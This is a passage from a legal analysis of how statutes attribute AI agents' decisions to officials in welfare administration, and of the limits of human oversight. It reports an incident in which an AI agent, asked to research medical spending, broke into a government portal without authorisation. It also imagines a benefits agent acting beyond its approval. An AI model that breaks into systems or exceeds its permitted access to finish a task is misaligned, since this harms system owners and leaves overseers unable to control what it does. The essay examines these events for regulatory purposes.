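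The Act also provides a simpler route, in which a practitioner whom MSD recognises sends a certificate electronically within 20 working days of issuing it. If the certificate arrives before the deadline and MSD accepts it, the client keeps the benefit without MSD having to be satisfied that the client's health is unchanged. A rules-based system could do much of this work. According to the New Zealand bill's explanatory note, automation will handle "aspects" of medical reviews, which would fit such a system. Agencies would be more tempted to use an AI agent for the letters, where their legal authority is weaker.

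With a rules-based system, an official can say beforehand what evidence would satisfy them, such as any certificate that covers the next two years. An AI agent may have to interpret a letter that says "unlikely to improve soon", which no official has considered in advance. Section 4 of New Zealand's Social Security Act, in the version Parliament published in September, also requires "every person" who exercises a power under the Act to have regard to certain principles, including that people for whom work is not appropriate should be supported. An agent is not a person, so the duty presumably falls on the official whom the law treats as deciding, even though that official has never seen the letter.

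The suspension is clearly a decision, but an approval to suspend clients who "do not respond" does not obviously cover a client whose doctor sent an inadequate reply. MSD might answer that an inadequate reply counts as no response, or that the approval document covers more than the public notice. The client's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, and people should be able to rely on the notice to know what a system may do.

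The first agent cannot delegate to the second a power that it does not hold. If MSD has approved both agents as parts of one system, passing work between them is much like one program calling another. If the second agent belongs to a contractor, and the first selected it while doing the job, the deeming provision probably does not cover the second agent's actions. The suspension letter would look the same in either case, so the client could not tell which had happened.

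### Mistakes and unauthorised acts

Suppose MSD has given the agent a broader approval that covers judging letters. If the agent misreads the letter, it has made a mistake in an approved task, so the suspension is still legally an official's decision and the client can appeal against it.

A decision probably still counts as the official's if the agent doesn't follow a working instruction, such as one to pass unclear letters to staff. Section 495B of Australia's Migration Act supports this view. It lets the minister replace a program's decision if the program "was not functioning correctly", which makes sense only if the faulty decision already counted as the minister's. It would also be strange if an agency could disown a decision because its own software didn't follow its instructions. But if MSD made the instruction a condition of the approval, an agent that didn't follow it would be acting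 without approval.

An agent might also do something that an official could lawfully do but that MSD never approved the agent to do, such as giving the client another 30 working days to find a better letter. No deeming provision applies to this extension, so MSD could argue that nobody granted it. The client would then be in much the same position as Joseph Pintarich, who relied on a computer-generated letter that the tax office later disowned. *Yorston* might help the client get to court, but would not necessarily make the extension valid.

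Finally, the agent might do something that no official could lawfully do, such as cancelling the benefit the day after the deadline instead of waiting eight weeks. If the approval covered cancellations, the cancellation would count as an official's decision, but it would be unlawful.

Parliament could protect the client who was given extra time by providing that an agency may not invoke the limits of its own approval against someone who reasonably relied on the system's act. Such a rule should probably cover only acts that an official had the power to perform, since otherwise an agent could in effect change the benefit rules by making promises.

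### What the statutes take for granted

The drafters seem to have had in mind a program that changes little after someone approves it, but an AI agent can change whenever its supplier updates the model or staff edit its instructions. MSD's standard, in the New Zealand Gazette, describes automation as replacing "repeatable processes" and requires regular monitoring to confirm that a system still produces "expected results". It also requires a compliance review at least every three years, which is a long time for an AI model to stay in use, and more often where the risk justifies it.

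Parliament could require each approval to name the version of the model and its instructions, and to lapse if either changes. This would go further than the French bar on algorithms that revise their own rules unchecked, because it would also cover changes that people make. But even an unaltered agent may accept a letter on Monday and reject an identical one on Tuesday. Legislation cannot make the agent consistent, although it could require the agency to measure how often it treats identical cases differently and set a limit.

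The statutes also depend on the program's design to limit what it can do. Section 6A is broad, but that mattered less when a program written to deduct debts could do nothing else. An AI agent can attempt anything that its access to the agency's systems allows. This assumption is the easiest to restore, because an Act can require the approval to list the agent's powers one by one, and the agency can refuse it access to everything else.

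Correction rules like section 101B's depend on somebody being able to tell whether a result is wrong. When a rules-based system misreads a date, an official can check the result against the rule. But two experienced assessors might disagree about the doctor's letter without either being wrong. If MSD ran the agent on the letter ten times and it accepted the letter four times, that would show that the client's income depended partly on chance, but not which answer was right. New Zealand's rule works better here because an official may substitute a more favourable decision without finding an error. Other legislatures could copy it, though somebody would still have to read enough letters to notice the problem.

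A court also needs a record. Sales says that a properly built automated system can leave a good audit trail, and in some respects an agent can leave a better one than an official does. Its log can record every document it opened and every message it sent. Legislation could require agencies to keep that log, along with the agent's instructions and the documents as the agent received them. This would avoid the problem in *Mehrara*, where the Canadian immigration department had deleted the officer's working notes. A truthful account of why the agent rejected the letter is harder to get. An agent can easily write a paragraph of reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the result.

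### How far official guidance reaches

Sales's November 2025 lecture describes the problem without using the word "agent". He defines AI as "self-directed and self-adaptive computer activity" and says the machine seems to be "interposed between any human agency and what it, the machine, does". He distinguishes systems that help an active human decision-maker from those where the human sits "over the loop" and takes no part in individual cases. The backlog agent is of the second kind. Such systems may change the nature of the decision enough to raise a question about whether the public body has the power to use them. An authorising provision answers part of that question, but the letter would still raise Sales's concern about discretion.

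MSD's 2026 standard does not mention agents but would probably apply to an agent, because it covers machine learning. It requires MSD to explain publicly how it uses automation to make each kind of decision. For an agent, MSD might have to describe the agent's goal, tools and limits on its actions, because the agent may not follow a fixed sequence of steps that MSD could publish.

The ministry's public description is more modest. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* says that the 2026 changes allow automation in "more rules-based processes". CCS Disability Action objects that MSD itself draws the line between simple and complex decisions, and adds that the New Zealand Law Society has also raised concerns about "black box" systems. The objection to MSD drawing the line is strong for agents, because MSD could introduce the backlog agent by changing its policy and approving the system,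 without going back to Parliament.

Australia's guidance on drafting new provisions would not stop an agency there from using an agent under section 6A either.

### What contract law can lend

Courts have already had to decide whose knowledge counts when computers deal with each other. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerned trades between two cryptocurrencies, Bitcoin and Ether. After a fault on Quoine's exchange, B2C2's trading program sold Ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were not binding because of unilateral mistake, a rule that can release one party if the other knew of the mistake. No human at either company knew about the trades as they happened.

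The majority ruled against Quoine, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. It considered what B2C2's programmer had known from the writing of the program until the contract was made. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept such an offer, and had acted to take advantage of this.

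That period is a useful idea for public law. A Secretary may have had no reason to doubt an agent at launch but learn in March that it keeps rejecting valid letters. If the Secretary leaves it running, a court reviewing a suspension in April could fairly take that knowledge into account.

Asking what the programmer had in mind is much less useful for AI agents. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the court relied on the fact that algorithms like those in the case generally do only what their programmers tell them to do. This reasoning works for a rules-based benefits system, where a court can ask what the people who wrote the rules had in mind. But the developers of a language model were not thinking about New Zealand's Supported Living Payment, and the officials who instructed the agent had not considered this letter.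 *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the corresponding problem for contracts, where a system may give different outputs for the same input and no human is involved.

Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. A similar test might suit AI agents better. A court could ask whether a reasonable official who read the doctor's letter could have rejected it, without having to establish what anyone actually thought. But this would test only whether the result was reasonable, whereas the Act requires MSD to be satisfied.

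In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline's policy did not allow this. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

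A government agency that blames its agent should fare no better. But the airline was free to give Moffatt a discount, so ordering it to pay did not make it exceed its legal powers. If MSD's agent promised a benefit that the Act did not allow, a court generally could not order MSD to pay it. The client might claim damages for a careless statement, but would have to prove that MSD owed a duty of care.

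The most developed set of rules is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation that the UN General Assembly recommended to states in December 2024. The UN's commission on trade law published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny that attribution. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law.

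All of this could go into a public-law statute with little change. An optional article on unexpected actions might also be useful. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. For example, a client could not rely on an agent's accidental payment of a million dollars but could rely on a plausible 30-day extension.

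The Model Law doesn't resolve the problem of the doctor's letter. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule for establishing a user's state of mind, for example from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation, but left the matter to judges. The guide also stresses that attribution does not determine liability, and that the Model Law is not meant to settle legal issues outside contracts, although its principles may offer guidance there.

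A more basic reason for caution about borrowing from contract law is that the parties to a contract have choices that MSD's clients lack. A company that lets an agent trade for it has chosen to take a risk, largely with its own money, and its trading partners can negotiate terms or go elsewhere. MSD's clients cannot choose another ministry, and they go without income when the agent makes a mistake.

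### Whether it should matter how the agent reached its result

The best argument for applying deeming provisions to AI agents is that the provisions make who decided independent of how the decision was made. A client whose payment is stopped need not prove whether a rule, a model or three cooperating agents stopped it, and an agency could not escape review by buying a more autonomous system. Under the Carltona principle, the law already treats a human officer's decision as the minister's without examining how the officer thinks. If deeming provisions covered only systems below some level of sophistication, courts would have to hear expert evidence about the software before considering the client's benefit.

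The opposing argument starts from the same comparison. The Carltona principle attributes to a minister a judgement that a responsible officer has made. Deeming a rules-based system's output to be the Secretary's is more artificial, but people still chose the rules, and a court can examine their choices. When an agent rejects the letter, there may be no human judgement about that kind of evidence to attribute to the Secretary. The provision still treats the rejection as if an official had read and weighed the letter. It also gives an agent that MSD has tested on thousands of letters the same legal status as one that somebody connected to the payment system last week, unless a separate rule on reliability or approval distinguishes them.

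The first argument is convincing about attribution. Excluding agents from the deeming provisions would mostly hurt the people affected, who would lose the clearest way to show that there is a decision to challenge. The second is convincing about authority to exercise judgement. A court could accept both by treating the suspension as an official's decision but holding it unlawful, because nobody was satisfied about the letter in the way the Act requires. It would be harder to hold the suspension unlawful on that ground if Parliament had expressly allowed a computer to form the required state of mind, as Australia's 2026 bill on disability support proposed. The client would then need the agent's records to show that its judgement was unreasonable or that the agent had overlooked something important.

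## Measured behaviour of AI agents and the officials who supervise them

The official who answers for an agent's decisions needs the agent's records as much as the client does. Deeming provisions assume that this official, or their staff, can choose a suitable system, check its work and correct its mistakes. Systems already in use work so fast that one person can check very little of what they do. When an AI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the company that built the agent did not record the incident for almost eight weeks.

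### How long one officer can spend on each case

Revenue NSW's program issued 1,517,748 garnishee orders in 2017–18, an average of about 4,158 a night. If one officer had checked each night's list over a seven-and-a-half-hour day without a break, they would have had about 6.5 seconds for each order.

The table shows how many officers the same list would need at slower speeds. The last row uses the hour and a half that the British government's witnesses in *Johnson* allowed for correcting a Universal Credit case by hand.

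| Time for each case | Cases one officer can check in a day | Officers needed for 4,158 cases |
|---|---|---|
| **6.5 seconds** | About 4,158 | 1 |
| **1 minute** | 450 | 10 |
| **5 minutes** | 90 | 47 |
| **90 minutes** | 5 | 832 |

A state revenue agency could probably afford ten officers. But in a minute an officer can confirm only a few facts on a screen, and it takes longer to read a debtor's letter and decide whether it changes anything.

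An agency could instead check a random sample properly. Suppose one officer spends five minutes on each of 90 cases a day, and the program gets one case in a thousand wrong. The error affects about four people a day, and each day's sample has about a 9% chance of including one of them. On average the officer would need about 12 days to find the first mistake, and by then the error would have affected about 50 people.

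Sampling finds common errors much faster than rare ones, if the officer recognises them. The unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments all had the same fault, so someone could have found it by comparing a single file with the amended Act.

AI agents make checking slower because there is more to check. The agent in the medical review example took four steps, so the officer with the 6.5-second limit would have about 1.6 seconds to check each one. An agent's mistakes may also not repeat. When a rules-based system misreads a date, staff can search for every case with the same date format, but finding one doctor's letter that an agent has misjudged may not help them much in finding others.

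### Automation bias

Even an officer with enough time may rely on an automated system more than the evidence justifies, a tendency called automation bias. The officer may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, a mistake that the green lights at Revenue NSW encouraged. The officer may also follow the system's recommendation although the file contradicts it, as might happen when the system gives a high fraud score.

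This is partly a side effect of accurate systems. If a program is right 999 times in a thousand, an officer who approves everything will nearly always be right and get little practice at spotting errors. In the sampling example, an officer who noticed only half of the errors they reviewed would take about 23 days to find the first one, and nearly 100 people would have been affected by then.

An agency also can't learn much from how often its officers overrule a program. A low rate could mean that the program is accurate or that officers aren't paying attention. The agency could find out which by planting cases with known errors among the real ones, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into security screeners' X-ray displays. The duty in Australia's Aged Care Act to take "all reasonable steps" might extend to such a test, but the Act does not expressly require one.

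### The break-in at the Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia where researchers could look up total spending on health services and subsidised medicines. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

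OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released in November, to reconstruct what the agent did next. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. Early on 19 June it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file.

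ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the incident to 18 July, citing Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. But OpenAI's account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), also places it in June.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". He was more concerned that the agent "wasn't asked to" break in. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

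Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, considers it "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent misaligned, a term for systems that pursue something their makers did not want. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), she says such models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". Both descriptions may be accurate. Nobody asked for a break-in, but training an agent to finish its task despite setbacks could make one more likely. For an agent that reviews benefits, the obstacle might be a missing medical certificate or the eight-week wait before it may cancel a payment.

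An official asked to approve this agent's task in advance would have had little reason to refuse. The instruction "Research medical spending" is harmless, and the agent took the unlawful step on its own after other routes had failed. A task description is therefore a poor guide to what an agent might do, and limits on its access are more useful. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would be reasonable for many tests, but an agent that has to write to clinics needs some outside connection.

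The incident is only limited evidence about agents that a department might use. The agent was running during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, without the usual safeguards on the company's public models. It also made no decisions about anyone's rights, so the incident cannot show how accurately an agent would assess a visa application or a doctor's letter.

The incident also does not show how often agents break into other people's computers. OpenAI found it in a review of "billions" of runs, and has notified dozens of outside organisations about its models' activity. This suggests that very few runs involved a break-in. But many of those runs may have given the agent no opportunity to reach anyone else's computers, and OpenAI could count only the incidents it found.

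### Almost twelve weeks before a warning

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company started looking because its agents had attacked several other platforms during tests in July, not because the Medicare run had raised an alarm at the time.

People could hardly have read all the runs in that review. At one second each, a billion runs would take one person nearly 32 years without sleep. OpenAI presumably used software to select the suspicious ones. A department whose agent handles many cases would probably have to do the same. Its officers would then rely on a second program to find out what the first had done, and they could trust that program too much as well.

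Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told Services Australia, in an email sent on 10 September to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon during a daily check and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. According to ABC News, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. By the time Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Services Australia had closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

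The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of these events, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", and it also found weaknesses in the government's own response. Agencies had good procedures for malicious attacks, but these were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early.

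Services Australia was the target of an agent it did not control, so its position differs from that of an agency that approves its own agent. But such an agency could still depend partly on the AI developer to learn of problems. PM&C observes that developers have the best view of their models' behaviour and emerging risks. If a department rents a model, the supplier may discover a dangerous tendency first, perhaps through another customer, while the department's Secretary remains legally responsible for the decisions. The review recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report safety problems within a fixed time. A department could already write such a deadline into its contract.

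### Who answered for the agent

OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. In late September it apologised and promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force. By then it had also announced a framework for disclosing cases in which its models acted without authorisation or evaded oversight. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company conceded it had handled the incident badly.

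Criminal responsibility is much harder to establish. Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be charged, and Walsh called for a prosecution. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, named unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence but called AI agents "a poor fit" for it. An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot have the intention or knowledge the offence requires. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had that intention or knowledge, although the agent may have done something they neither directed nor foresaw.

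Powers that depend on an official being "satisfied" raise a similar difficulty, but a deeming provision can at least attribute those decisions to someone. A criminal court would need much clearer statutory wording before it treated a company's executives as having intended a break-in they knew nothing about.

Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator the same day and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not quickly report cybersecurity incidents.

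One recommendation is to create a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if an AI model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company had intended the harm, but they would still have to decide which steps were reasonable for a system whose behaviour its developers may not be able to predict.

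The proposed offence resembles the System Governor's duty under the Aged Care Act, but adds a criminal penalty for failure. It is also aimed at developers. A department that gave a well-made agent too much access, or ignored months of warnings about it, might not be covered, because an outside company had developed the model.

Independent checks also need people who can do them. The government wants its AI Safety Institute to assess models, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" A Secretary who must supervise an agent would need staff with many of the same skills.
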